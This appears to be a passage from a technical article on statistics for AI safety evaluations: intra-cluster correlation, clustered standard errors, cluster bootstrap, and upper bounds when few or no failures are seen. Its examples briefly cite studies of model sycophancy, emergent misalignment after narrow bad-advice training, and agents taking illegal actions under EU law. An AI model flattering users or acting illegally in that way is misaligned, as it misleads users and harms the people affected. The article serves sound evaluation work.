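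In medical statistics, *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* warns that estimates of ρ are often very imprecise, especially with few clusters, and recommends reporting a confidence interval for ρ. It also notes that for yes-or-no outcomes, ρ depends on how common the outcome is. If a model update halves the failure rate, a value of ρ measured before the update may therefore no longer apply.

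The choice of estimator for ρ also matters, even with hundreds of clusters. Noonan studied 14,041 sentences from 946 documents, each with an error score from a model that finds names in text, and asked how often a score exceeded the 90th percentile. The ANOVA method gave a ρ of 0.063, while a method based on the variance of the counts in each document gave 0.037. For samples of about 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents, these estimates implied effective sample sizes of 372 and 497. Repeated sampling gave 485, close to the second method's result. The two methods weight large and small documents differently, so their estimates differ when ρ varies from document to document.

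Finally, ρ must describe the outcome that the evaluator counts. Software that fits a logistic model reports a correlation on an unobserved underlying scale. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, a study of diabetes care in UK general practices, found that for clinical events these values were much larger than the correlations between yes-or-no outcomes, which the design effect uses. Correlations between numerical scores can instead be too low. Noonan scored a model on 11,873 reading questions grouped by paragraph and estimated the correlation between scores in the same paragraph at −0.003. The correlation for whether a score was in the top tenth was 0.064. An evaluator who measures the correlation between severity ratings from 1 to 5 therefore still doesn't know the correlation between failures.

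### Why ρ is often small when failures are rare

The formula ρ = Var(p_c)/[p(1 − p)], where p_c is a cluster's own failure rate, puts a ceiling on ρ. Let p_max be the failure rate of the worst cluster. No p_c exceeds p_max, so p_c² is at most p_max × p_c, and the average of p_c² is at most p_max × p. Subtracting p² gives

Var(p_c) ≤ p(p_max − p), and so ρ ≤ (p_max − p)/(1 − p).

The right-hand side never exceeds p_max, so ρ cannot exceed the failure rate of the worst cluster. It reaches the bound only if every cluster either never fails or fails at the rate p_max.

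In the template example, an average failure rate of 0.4% and a ρ of 0.05 require at least one template to fail on 5.4% or more of its queries, over 13 times the average. In the simplest population that fits these figures, about 15 of the 200 templates fail at that rate and the rest never fail. An evaluator with good reason to believe that no template fails on more than 1% of its queries could conclude that ρ is at most 0.006. However, the highest rate in a sample is an unreliable estimate of p_max, because a template with a high failure rate may have no failures in its first 50 queries, and the evaluator may not have sampled the worst template at all.

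Even a small ρ can produce a large design effect when clusters are large. At ρ = 0.006, the design effect is 1.3 for clusters of 50 queries but 61 for clusters of 10,000, which a busy application can easily send. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* cites five community trials with average cluster sizes from 3,934 to 27,953 people, in which ρ for maternal death was at most 0.00051. At that value, the design effect would be 3 for the smallest of those sizes and 15 for the largest. However, the researchers who ran the analysis warned that estimates of ρ for such a rare outcome are unlikely to be reliable.

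Because ρ changes with the event, one dataset can have several effective sample sizes. In Noonan's documents, ρ was 0.135 for scores above the median and 0.027 for scores in the top 5%, so about 1,000 sentences had an effective sample size of 217 in the first case and 621 in the second. If these scores measured the severity of a failure, clustering would distort the standard error less for severe failures than for mild ones. But the estimated rate of severe failures would still have a larger relative error, because severe failures would be rarer.

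ρ does not always fall as failures become rarer. If one template in a thousand always fails and the others never do, the failure rate is only 0.1% but ρ is 1. Noonan also constructs clusters in which ρ rises as the event becomes rarer. Evaluators should expect a small ρ when rare failures are scattered and each template or user has a low failure rate, and a large ρ when a rare fault makes every query from the affected templates or users fail.

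### Correlations measured in language models

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that outcomes are correlated across benchmark prompts. They recorded how between eight and 14 models did on each prompt in each of four benchmarks. They then shuffled every model's results across the prompts, which preserved its overall score but broke any link between prompts. On the three benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, the distribution of similarities between prompts clearly differed between the real and shuffled data. On the fourth, which asks for news summaries, prompts were more similar on average in the real data than in the shuffled data.

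Some of their individual tests showed no effect. One of these measured the similarity of two prompts as the share of models with the same result on both, and the average similarity was no higher than after shuffling. This test could not have detected an effect, because the number of prompt pairs on which a model has the same result depends only on how many prompts it got right, and shuffling leaves that number unchanged.

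Ailem and colleagues also looked for the cause. Prompts with similar wording had similar results only for the news summaries. On a benchmark of logical inference, prompts had similar results when people's written explanations of the models' errors were similar, such as a failure to do arithmetic. An evaluator who groups prompts by wording could miss clusters like these.

These tests do not measure ρ. Some prompts are hard for nearly every model, which is enough to make the models' results similar even if the evaluator drew each prompt independently and the binomial standard error is sound.

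More recent work does report ρ. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Eight model variants answered 350 adversarial prompts under three sets of instructions, giving 8,830 responses, including some repeats. Each prompt produced about 25 responses, so Keough treated prompts as clusters when calculating ρ. *Who Gets Named* (2026) did the same for whether models name individuals in their answers.

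*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, with about 45 questions generated from each rule. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) has language models judge the same item ten times.

| Source | Cluster | ρ | Design effect | Nominal sample | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keough | Prompt | 0.171 | 5.15 | 8,830 | about 1,716 |
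| *Who Gets Named* | Prompt | 0.258 | 5.90 | 2,400 | 407 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | Rule | 0.87 to 0.91 | about 40 | roughly 5,000 | 127 to 133 |
| *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* | Item judged | 0.50 to 0.93 | 5.5 to 9.3 | 10 | 1.07 to 1.81 |

The last two rows are close to the extreme case in which each cluster counts as one observation. In *DiagnosticIQ*, a model that answers one question from a rule correctly will nearly always answer the others from that rule correctly, so the effective sample size is only a little larger than the number of rules. For an accuracy of 75%, the correction widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Repeated judgments are also highly correlated, so ten judgments of an item by one model give less information than two independent judgments would, and even unlimited repetition would not add much.

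Keough concludes that the audit's published confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. That factor is right for the average over all 8,830 responses but too large for many of the audit's averages over fewer responses. The average for one Gemini variant under one set of instructions uses a single response to most prompts, so clustering by prompt barely affects it. The average over all eight variants without protective instructions uses about eight responses per prompt. If ρ were the same for that average, the design effect would be about 2.3 and the intervals about 1.5 times too narrow. Comparisons between model generations benefit from using the same prompts, because a prompt that is hard for all of them does not favour any one. When Keough compared the generations prompt by prompt, the differences remained very clear.

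Sycophancy is the closest of these outcomes to a safety failure, but the match is imperfect. Keough scored responses from 1 to 5 and also gave each a pass-or-fail verdict based on whether the model refused or complied. The audit reports a single ρ without specifying which of these measures it is for, and ρ could be quite different for the verdict, which only about 4% of responses failed. The prompts were also adversarial, and another model wrote most of them, so 0.171 is not an estimate for ordinary traffic.

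Published values of ρ for harmful outputs are hard to find. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures for leading AI models and found that none reported how outcomes depended on one another. To show what this omission could hide, Kaur gives the example of a benchmark with 25 prompts from each template and a ρ of 0.1. The design effect is then 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal size.

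Anthropic disclosed that in one of the four flagged cases for Claude 2, about half of the responses sampled for that prompt were bad. If this were true of all four prompts and the other 324 never produced a bad response, the failure rate per response would be 0.6% and ρ would be about 0.50. With five responses per prompt, the design effect would be 3, and the 1,640 responses would have an effective sample size of about 550.

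## Confidence intervals built from clusters

Calculating the design effect requires a value for ρ, which is hard to estimate when failures are rare. An evaluator who knows which cluster each outcome came from can instead compute a *clustered standard error*, which is based on how far each cluster departs from the average and does not require ρ. Social scientists developed the method, and Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends it for any evaluation whose questions come in related groups.

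### The formula term by term

Let s_ic be the score of query i in cluster c, with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let s̄ be the average of all n scores. Miller's formula is

SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄).

The first term is the ordinary squared standard error. The triple sum adds up the products of deviations from the average for every ordered pair of different queries within each cluster. A pair of failures contributes (1 − s̄)², which is nearly 1 when failures are rare. A failure paired with a pass contributes a small negative amount, and two passes contribute a tiny positive one. If outcomes within clusters are unrelated, these products roughly cancel. Pairs from different clusters do not appear, as in the derivation of the design effect.

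For pass-or-fail outcomes there is a shorter version. If cluster c has m_c queries and k_c failures, its excess is k_c − m_c p̂, the number of failures beyond what the average rate p̂ would give. Apart from a negligible adjustment,

SE(clustered) = (1/n) √Σ_c (k_c − m_c p̂)².

The earlier sample had 200 templates with 50 queries each and 40 failures in all. The average rate is 0.4%, so the expected count is 0.2 failures per template. If two templates have 20 failures each, their excesses are 19.8 and every other template's is −0.2. The squares of the excesses add up to 792, which gives a standard error of 0.28 percentage points, compared with a naive value of 0.063. If the failures are instead scattered, with one in each of 32 templates and two in each of four others, the squares add up to 40 and the clustered standard error is also about 0.063 percentage points.

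Miller compared clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. The effective sample size is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the unclustered one.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive | Clustered | Ratio | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, reading comprehension | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
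| MGSM, school mathematics in ten languages | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but only about a third of the effective sample size. Its clusters are larger, averaging 16 questions per passage compared with three in RACE-H, and scores within them also seem to be more alike. Although both are reading tests, an evaluator could not have guessed the correction for one from the other.

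### When cluster sizes vary

If an evaluator samples users and takes whatever queries they sent, the number of queries and the number of failures are both random. The failure rate per query is then a ratio of two random totals, Σk_c / Σm_c. The usual approximation for the variance of such a ratio gives the same sum of squared excesses, so the clustered standard error already accounts for the varying number of queries. The ratio is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias falls in inverse proportion to the number of clusters.

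Unlike the design-effect formula, this calculation does not assume that a cluster's size is unrelated to its failure rate. The difference matters when heavy users' queries fail more or less often than other users' queries. In the earlier example, 900 users send ten queries each and one user sends 1,000. If 50 of the 10,000 queries fail, the naive standard error is 0.071 percentage points, regardless of which users' queries fail.

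| Failures of the heavy user | Failures of the others | Rate per query | Average of the users' rates | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 users with one each | 0.5% | 0.55% | 0.085 points |
| 5 | 45 users with one each | 0.5% | 0.50% | 0.065 points |
| 50 | none | 0.5% | 0.006% | 0.450 points |

A heavy user with no failures has an excess of only −5, because the number of failures cannot go below zero, while one with failures on 5% of queries has an excess of 45. So when failures are rare, heavy users with high failure rates widen the interval far more than heavy users with low ones.

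The rate per query and the average of the users' rates, which are far apart in the last row, are linked by

rate per query = average of the users' rates + Cov(m, r) / m̄,

where r is a user's failure rate, m the number of queries that user sends, and m̄ its mean. If heavy users fail more often, the covariance is positive and the rate per query is the higher of the two. An interval for one of these rates is no use for the other.

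The choice of weights can matter just as much for repeated outputs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why training a model on narrow bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. In one experiment, Nadaf induced this behaviour artificially and had another model judge 700 outputs. The rate was 45.4% when averaged within each question and then across questions, and 50.4% when every output counted equally. A third count, which also included answers close to the topic of the bad advice, gave 58.3%.

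The number of outputs per question explains the gap between the first two figures. Nadaf sampled 50 outputs for each of eight standard questions and four for each of 75 others, so the eight made up under 10% of the questions but 57% of the outputs. Unless the excluded answers were very unevenly distributed, the eight must have had a higher rate than the rest. Because the test design set those proportions, the output-level rate reflects that design more than real use.

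### Resampling whole clusters

The *bootstrap* estimates how much a result would vary between samples by drawing new samples from the existing one. In a *cluster bootstrap* for the template example, a computer draws 200 templates at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all of a template's queries each time it draws that template. It then divides total failures by total queries, and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting failure rates form a 95% confidence interval.

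Resampling single queries instead would break up the clusters and give roughly the naive interval. *Who Gets Named*, which tested how often models name individual professionals, resampled whole prompts 10,000 times to compare the sources cited in different kinds of answer. Resampling single responses would have made those intervals about a third too narrow. In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, an audit of which brands models recommend, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) likewise resampled 50 whole prompts when they needed to distinguish between models. For many headline figures, they kept intervals that treat each brand in each run as independent, but warned that these are too narrow.

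Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average, since the formula gives the standard error directly. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as the ratio of two models' failure rates. It can also give a lopsided interval, which suits rare failures better than an estimate plus or minus a fixed margin.

*Generalized estimating equations*, or GEE, extend clustered standard errors to regression, for example to test whether failures depend on language after controlling for topic. The analyst assumes a pattern of correlation within clusters, which determines how much weight each cluster gets. The method computes standard errors from the clusters' observed departures from the fitted model, so with many clusters the standard errors remain valid even if the assumed pattern is wrong.

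That assumption can still change what the regression estimates. If the analyst assumes independence and includes no explanatory variables, GEE gives the rate per query and the clustered standard error above. A common alternative assumes the same ρ for every pair in a cluster and weights each cluster by m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. At ρ = 0.05, the user with 1,000 queries gets less weight than three users with ten queries each, rather than the weight of 100 such users. In the last row of the heavy-user table, the estimated failure rate would drop from 0.5% to about 0.016%. Independence is the safer assumption for estimating how many queries fail.

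### Which level to cluster on

Queries often sit in templates, templates in applications, and applications in customers. Suppose an evaluator picks 20 customers at random, then five applications for each, four templates for each application and 25 queries for each template, 10,000 queries in all. Each query shares its template with 24 others, its application but not its template with 75, and its customer but not its application with 400. Let the correlations for these three kinds of pair be 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The design effect is

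1 + 24 × 0.05 + 75 × 0.02 + 400 × 0.01 = 7.7.

The weakest correlation adds the most, because it applies to by far the most pairs. Clustering at a lower level leaves those pairs out. At a failure rate of 1%, the standard errors would be about as follows:

| Cluster on | Number of clusters | Design effect included | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.10 points |
| Template | 400 | 2.2 | 0.15 points |
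| Application | 100 | 3.7 | 0.19 points |
| Customer | 20 | 7.7 | 0.28 points |

Clustering on customers also accounts for correlation at every lower level, since two queries from one template share a customer. As a rule, the evaluator should cluster on the largest unit that was sampled at random, here the customer, provided that the claim is meant to extend to other such units. If the company has only 20 customers and the claim concerns only them, the choice of customers adds no uncertainty. The evaluator can then measure each application's excess against its own customer's failure rate and cluster on applications.

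*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports intervals both with and without clustering. The benchmark tests whether AI agents, models that can operate software tools, break EU law while carrying out ordinary requests. Its 600 requests are 60 written by hand and nine variations of each, in which a language model changed the names, numbers and phrasing. Each model attempted every request ten times, and its score for a request was the share of usable attempts without an illegal action.

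GPT-4.1 acted legally 49.5% of the time. The naive 95% interval is 45.7% to 53.2%, and the interval clustered on the original requests is 40.2% to 58.8%. For six of the seven models, the clustered interval is 2.5 to 3.0 times as wide as the naive one. The 600 requests are therefore equivalent to about 65 to 100 independent ones, not many more than the 60 originals. The two published intervals for Gemini 2.5 Flash are identical. The naive one is probably a misprint, because it is as wide as the other models' clustered intervals.

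The 60 originals are grouped into six scenarios, such as a car insurer processing accident footage, each with its own system prompt and tools. A flaw in one system prompt could affect all ten originals in that scenario. Lichkovski and colleagues chose the scenarios to represent six areas of law, so clustering on originals is reasonable for claims about requests within those scenarios. It does not support claims about how often agents break EU law in general, and six scenarios would be very few for estimating that rate.

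The level can also determine whether a result is statistically significant. Nadaf tested whether restricting what a model can change during training reduces later misbehaviour, using 195 test items based on 75 prompts. The p-value was 0.033 when each item counted as one observation, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. It rose to 0.052 when each prompt counted as one observation, even though the estimated effect was larger. Nadaf uses the prompt as the unit throughout and reports both results where they differ. Choosing the level before seeing the results prevents an evaluator from picking the more favourable one afterwards.

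Groups can overlap without one containing the other, as when many users share a template and each user has several templates. The evaluator can then add the variance clustered by user to the variance clustered by template and subtract the variance clustered by user-template pair, which the sum counts twice. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough (2026)*, a paper on how bad examples in a prompt can affect a model's unrelated answers, takes a similar approach with resampling. It averages repeated outputs to the same question, then resamples along more than one grouping, including templates when a result combines several. A stricter analysis in the paper uses families of questions with similar meanings in place of individual questions.

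### Where these intervals fail

All of these methods need a fair number of clusters, because they estimate the variation between clusters from those in the sample. With only one cluster, the clustered standard error is always zero, because departures from a sample's own average add up to zero. With a few clusters, it is imprecise and too small on average. A common correction for clusters of equal size multiplies the variance by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of clusters, and replaces 1.96 with the larger value from a t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. This makes the interval 58% wider with five clusters, 22% wider with ten and 4% wider with 50. Clusters of unequal size need a larger correction, because most of the information comes from a few of them.

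A single dominant cluster can make a confidence interval unreliable even when there are many other clusters. In the earlier example, an automated application sends 9,000 of 10,000 queries without a failure, while 100 people send ten each and 5% of theirs fail. If 50 people have one failure each, the clustered interval for the overall rate of 0.5% runs from −0.4% to 1.4%. But the formula measures each cluster's excess against the overall average, and the application supplies most of that average, so its excess looks small. In the cluster bootstrap, about 37% of resamples leave the application out and have a failure rate of around 5%, so the interval runs from below 0.2% to above 5%. Neither interval is reliable, since the evaluator has seen only one application of this size. It would be better to report the application separately and give the people's failure rate as 5%, with a clustered interval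 of 4% to 6%.

The methods also become unreliable if only one or two clusters contain failures. Suppose that all 40 failures in the template example come from one template, which fails on 80% of its queries. A bootstrap sample misses that template with probability (199/200)²⁰⁰, or 37%. The lower limit of the interval is therefore zero, even though the evaluator has seen 40 failures and the rate cannot be zero. The upper limit is 1.2%, which is too low. With one bad template in 200, the exact binomial method gives an upper limit of 2.75% for the share of templates that are bad. If that share of templates each failed on 80% of their queries, the overall failure rate would be 2.2%.

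The same 37% applies to the evaluator's own sample. If one template in 200 is bad in the wider population, 37% of evaluators who draw 200 templates will draw no bad ones. They will see no failures and calculate a standard error of zero, whether or not they cluster. A nominal 95% confidence interval would therefore contain the true failure rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions to test how often intervals contain the true score. They drew 100 true scores evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets of each size for each score, and repeated this five times. When the questions were independent, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. In the clustered simulations, each cluster had its own success rate, and the spread of those rates varied between datasets. Neither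 the intervals based on the naive standard error nor those based on the clustered one had correct coverage in small samples. Of the methods tested, only a Bayesian interval from a model that included the clusters had correct coverage at every size.

The simulations were demanding because the correlation within clusters was often high. Bowyer and colleagues drew cluster rates from beta distributions with a concentration parameter d, which implies ρ = 1/(1 + d), and half of the values they drew for d would give a ρ above 0.59. The data also came from the same distributions that the Bayesian method assumed, which favours that method, although in further tests with mismatched assumptions it generally did no worse than the standard intervals. Only about 1% of the simulated cases had failure rates below 1%, and no dataset had more than 100 questions. The results give good reason to distrust clustered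 standard errors in small evaluations, but they do not show how well those standard errors work with hundreds of clusters or with rare failures.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Clustering usually makes an estimate less precise, but as in Keough's audit, it can help a comparison between models that answer the same prompts, because shared difficulty cancels out. For models A and B, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

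√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. If they came from separate sets of prompts, r would be zero. When the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance by the fraction r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller puts the reduction in such a case at a third, but his formula gives a half.) If the prompts come in clusters, the differences within a cluster are usually correlated too, so the evaluator should still apply the clustered formula, with each score replaced by the difference between the models' scores.

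In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Qwen3 8B acted legally 7.3 percentage points more often than Kimi K2. If the two models' results are treated as unpaired, the margin of error for this difference is 4.2 points with naive standard errors and 11.4 points with clustered ones, so the difference exceeds the margin only with the naive errors. But both models answered the same requests, so their results may be correlated, and a positive correlation would reduce the margin. With clustered standard errors, the margin would be 8.1 points if the correlation were 0.5 and 5.1 points if it were 0.8, and only the latter is smaller than the difference. The published intervals can't be used to calculate this correlation, so they don't establish whether the difference exceeds the margin of error.

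*Who Gets Named* shows how much correcting for clustering can weaken the evidence for a difference. In July 2026, four models each answered 120 prompts five times, including requests for the best estate agent in Warsaw. Clustering reduces these 2,400 responses to an effective sample size of 407. Nine of the English prompts had exact translations. Models named an individual in 36.7% of responses to the English versions and 15.6% of responses to the translations. A test that treated the 360 responses as independent gave a p-value of 0.0000073. After a correction for clustering, the p-value was 0.074, and a test on the nine pairs of prompts gave 0.095. The difference may well be real, but nine pairs are too few to establish it.

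The evidence for differences between models was much stronger. Grok 4.5 named someone in 38.0% of its responses and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 9.3%. All four models answered every prompt, and the paper's permutation test shuffled outcomes among them within each prompt 20,000 times, giving a p-value below 0.0001. Dividing the sample size by the design effect would have been a mistake for this test because it compared models within prompts.

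In comparisons between prompts, where each prompt belongs to only one of the two groups, calculating ρ over both groups together can also inflate the design effect. The calculation treats the difference between the groups as random variation among prompts. For prompts about Vilnius in English and Lithuanian, *Who Gets Named* found a design effect of 5.35 when it pooled the two languages and 3.83 when it calculated the effect within each language.

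Pairing helps only to the extent that models fail on the same prompts. When two models each fail on 0.4% of queries but on different templates, the correlation between their failures is close to zero, so pairing adds almost no precision. If a template makes one model fail more often and the other less often, the correlation is negative and the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one. Bowyer and colleagues found that with few questions, the standard paired interval contained the true difference less often than it should.

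## When few or no failures are observed

Suppose one application in 100 fails on 10% of its queries and the rest never fail, so the true failure rate is 0.1%. An evaluator picks 100 applications at random and sends 1,000 queries through each. A faulty application would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 queries, but there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 is faulty. In that case the evaluator sees 100,000 queries without a failure, and the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.003%, when the true rate is about 33 times higher.

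Another 900,000 queries through the same applications without a failure would lower the bound to 0.0003%, even further from the truth. The clustered standard error does not help, because it is zero when no cluster has a failure.

### The range of possible bounds

If the evaluator kept only one query from each application, the remaining 100 queries would be independent, because the evaluator picked the applications at random. With no failures among them, the rule of three gives a bound of 3%. This bound holds however strongly failures cluster, because it doesn't use the other 99,900 queries. Including those queries can only lower the bound, to as little as 0.003% if all the queries are independent.

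For K clusters of m queries each, the 95% bound after no failures lies between 3/n and 3/K, where n = Km. All m queries in a cluster with failure rate p_c pass with probability (1 − p_c)ᵐ. Averaged over clusters, this probability is at most 1 − p, where p is the average failure rate, because passing every query cannot be likelier than passing the first. It is at least (1 − p)ᵐ, because (1 − p_c)ᵐ is a convex function of p_c, and the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average. Variation between clusters therefore makes a sample with no failures more likely at any given failure rate, so such a sample gives a weaker upper bound.

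The ends of the range differ by a factor of m, which is 1,000 here. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how failure rates vary between clusters.

### The beta-binomial chance of no failures

The usual assumption is the *beta-binomial model*. Each cluster has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. Queries within a cluster fail independently at that cluster's rate. If the beta distribution has parameters a and b, its mean is p = a/(a + b), and the intra-cluster correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

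The first query in a cluster passes with probability b/(a + b). Every pass makes a low failure rate more likely, so after i passes the next query passes with probability (b + i)/(a + b + i). Multiplying these gives the chance that a cluster of m queries has no failures:

P(clean cluster) = [b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)].

The chance that all K clusters have no failures is this product raised to the power K, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%.

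A query that follows i clean ones from the same cluster fails with probability p(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + iρ), so it counts (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + iρ) as much as an independent query. The tenth clean query from a cluster counts half as much as the first at ρ = 0.1, and a tenth as much at ρ = 0.5. A cluster's total weight w is the sum of these weights, and the bound is about 3/(Kw).

For 100 clusters of ten queries, w is 10 if the queries are independent, 7.0 at ρ = 0.1 and 2.9 at ρ = 0.5. The evaluator could instead put the effective sample size, n_eff, into the rule of three, but this shortcut gives different answers:

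| ρ | Beta-binomial bound | Highest bound for any pattern of cluster rates | Rule of three with n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.01 | 0.31% | 0.31% | 0.33% |
| 0.1 | 0.43% | 0.46% | 0.57% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.65% |
| 1 | 2.95% | 2.95% | 3.0% |

The methods disagree because n_eff matches the variance of the estimate, not the probability of seeing no failures. A single cluster contributes at most 1/ρ to n_eff. Under the beta-binomial model, the evidence from a cluster with no failures keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of m, because more queries without a failure rule out lower and lower failure rates for that cluster.

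The third column of the table assumes only the values of p and ρ, not a beta distribution. Under that assumption, a sample with no failures is most likely when every cluster either never fails or fails at the same rate, ρ + p(1 − ρ). The applications in the opening example follow exactly this pattern, with a ρ of about 0.1.

Even an evaluator who knew that ρ would get a beta-binomial bound of 0.07%, below the true rate of 0.1%, because the beta distribution has the wrong shape for this population. Under a beta distribution with that average and ρ, about 4.2% of applications would have at least one failure in 1,000 queries, so the chance of seeing no failures in 100 applications would be 1.4%. In the actual population, only 1% of applications have any failures, so the chance is 37%.

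The shortcut gives 0.3% in this case, which is above the true rate. With the correct ρ and at least a few dozen clusters, it gives a safe bound for any pattern of failure rates. To see why, let X be the number of failures in one cluster and D the design effect. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that a cluster has at least one failure with probability at least E[X]²/E[X²], which is about mp/D when failures are rare. The probability of no failures in any of the K clusters is therefore at most about exp(−Kmp/D), or exp(−p × n_eff), which is 5% when p = 3/n_eff.

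The shortcut can be far too cautious when cluster sizes vary. In the earlier example, 900 users send ten queries each and one user sends 1,000. At ρ = 0.05, the effective sample size is about 1,560, so the shortcut gives a bound of 0.19% when there are no failures. If the evaluator deleted the heavy user's 1,000 queries, the effective sample size would rise to about 6,200 and the bound would fall to 0.05%. But including queries without failures should not raise the bound. The beta-binomial bound is about 0.04% with or without the heavy user, whose queries add about as much evidence as those of nine ordinary users.

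### Where ρ can come from

A sample without failures contains no information about ρ. The variation between and within clusters is zero, so the ANOVA estimator becomes 0/0. A more elaborate model does not help, because a failure rate of zero fits the data perfectly with any value of ρ.

A single failure hardly helps, because with clusters of equal size the ANOVA estimate is then exactly zero, whichever cluster the failure is in. An evaluator who relied on this estimate would use the full n as the effective sample size and calculate a two-sided upper limit of about 5.6/n, however strongly failures actually cluster.

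The evaluator must therefore assume a value for ρ or borrow one, possibly from an earlier version of the model that did fail or from a milder kind of failure in the same test. For example, if no output gave working instructions for a poison but 200 gave unwise medical advice, the evaluator can estimate ρ for the bad advice and use that value. But ρ can change with the event, as it did in Noonan's documents, so a borrowed value may be too high or much too low.

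Since the data cannot determine ρ, the evaluator should give the bound for several values of it. For 100 clusters of ten queries, the evaluator could report that the failure rate is below 0.43% if ρ is 0.1 and below 1.0% if ρ is 0.5, which shows readers how much the bound depends on the assumed value. Reporting a bound of 0.30% without mentioning ρ amounts to assuming that ρ is zero. An evaluator could also put a prior distribution on the clusters' failure rates, as hierarchical models do.

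### Clusters that nobody sampled

In the opening example, 1,000 queries without a failure through one application give a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on that application's failure rate. A hundred such bounds put no limit on the failure rate of an application that the evaluator did not test. If a share q of applications is faulty, a random sample of K applications misses them all with probability (1 − q)ᴷ. When q is 1%, the evaluator must sample 299 applications to have a 95% chance of including a faulty one.

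People who know a system may find it easier to judge p_max, the worst failure rate that any application could have, than to judge ρ. By the same convexity argument, a clean sample is most likely when every application either never fails or fails at p_max, and the upper bound is about

3 p_max / (K × [1 − (1 − p_max)ᵐ]).

For 100 applications with 1,000 clean queries each, it takes these values:

| Highest failure rate of any application | 95% upper bound on the overall rate |
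|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.003% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 3% |

The rule of three is close to correct here only if no application fails on more than about one query in 1,000. If a broken template or an outdated document could make an application fail on every query, 100,000 queries without a failure give no tighter a bound on the failure rate than 100 would.

Rare clusters do more harm still if they are more common in deployment than in the test. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a language model tested on text in which toxic language is rare, and then used by a group of people who write that way most of the time. Let ε be the chance that one independent test draw belongs to the rare kind, δ its share of deployment, and L the amount by which it raises the failure rate. A test of m independent draws misses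 it entirely with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimating the deployment failure rate from such a test, there is a model for which the average error is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof compares two models that behave identically except on the rare kind of input. If the test includes no inputs of that kind, its results are the same for both models, and no estimate can be close to both true failure rates.

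The formula requires independent draws, so in a clustered test m is the number of clusters. Suppose faulty applications are 1% of those available for testing but receive 20% of deployment traffic and fail on 10% of queries. The deployment failure rate is then 2%. With 100 applications in the test, the formula gives a minimum average error of 0.18 percentage points. An evaluator who instead set m to the number of queries, 100,000, would get a minimum error of practically zero.

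### False certification

In a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, Kaur uses "false certification" for a test that finds no harmful output from a model whose true harm rate is p. With n independent prompts, the probability of false certification is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 73.1% chance of passing StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and a 59.4% chance of passing AdvBench (520 prompts). Reducing the chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, more than in any of the eight test sets Kaur compares. At a harm rate of 1%, it would take only 299 prompts, and seven of the eight test sets have at least that many.

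Kaur points out that clustering raises these probabilities, because it makes a clean sample more likely at any given harm rate, but calculates them only for independent prompts. The beta-binomial formula gives them for clustered prompts. Suppose 520 prompts came from 20 templates with 26 prompts each, and ρ was 0.1. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the chance of false certification would rise from 59% to 78%. At a harm rate of 1%, it would rise from 0.5% to 8%, and the test would no longer meet the 5% standard. To meet it, the evaluator would need 24 such templates, or 624 prompts, compared with 299 prompts if they were independent.

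The probability that a model with a clean result is unsafe depends on how likely the model was to be unsafe beforehand and on how often a safer model would also pass, so it need not be 5% even when the chance of false certification is 5%. Kaur therefore compares two harm rates, p and half of p, and divides the chance of a clean result under the first by the chance under the second. Multiplying the prior odds that the harm rate is p rather than half of p by this ratio gives the new odds.

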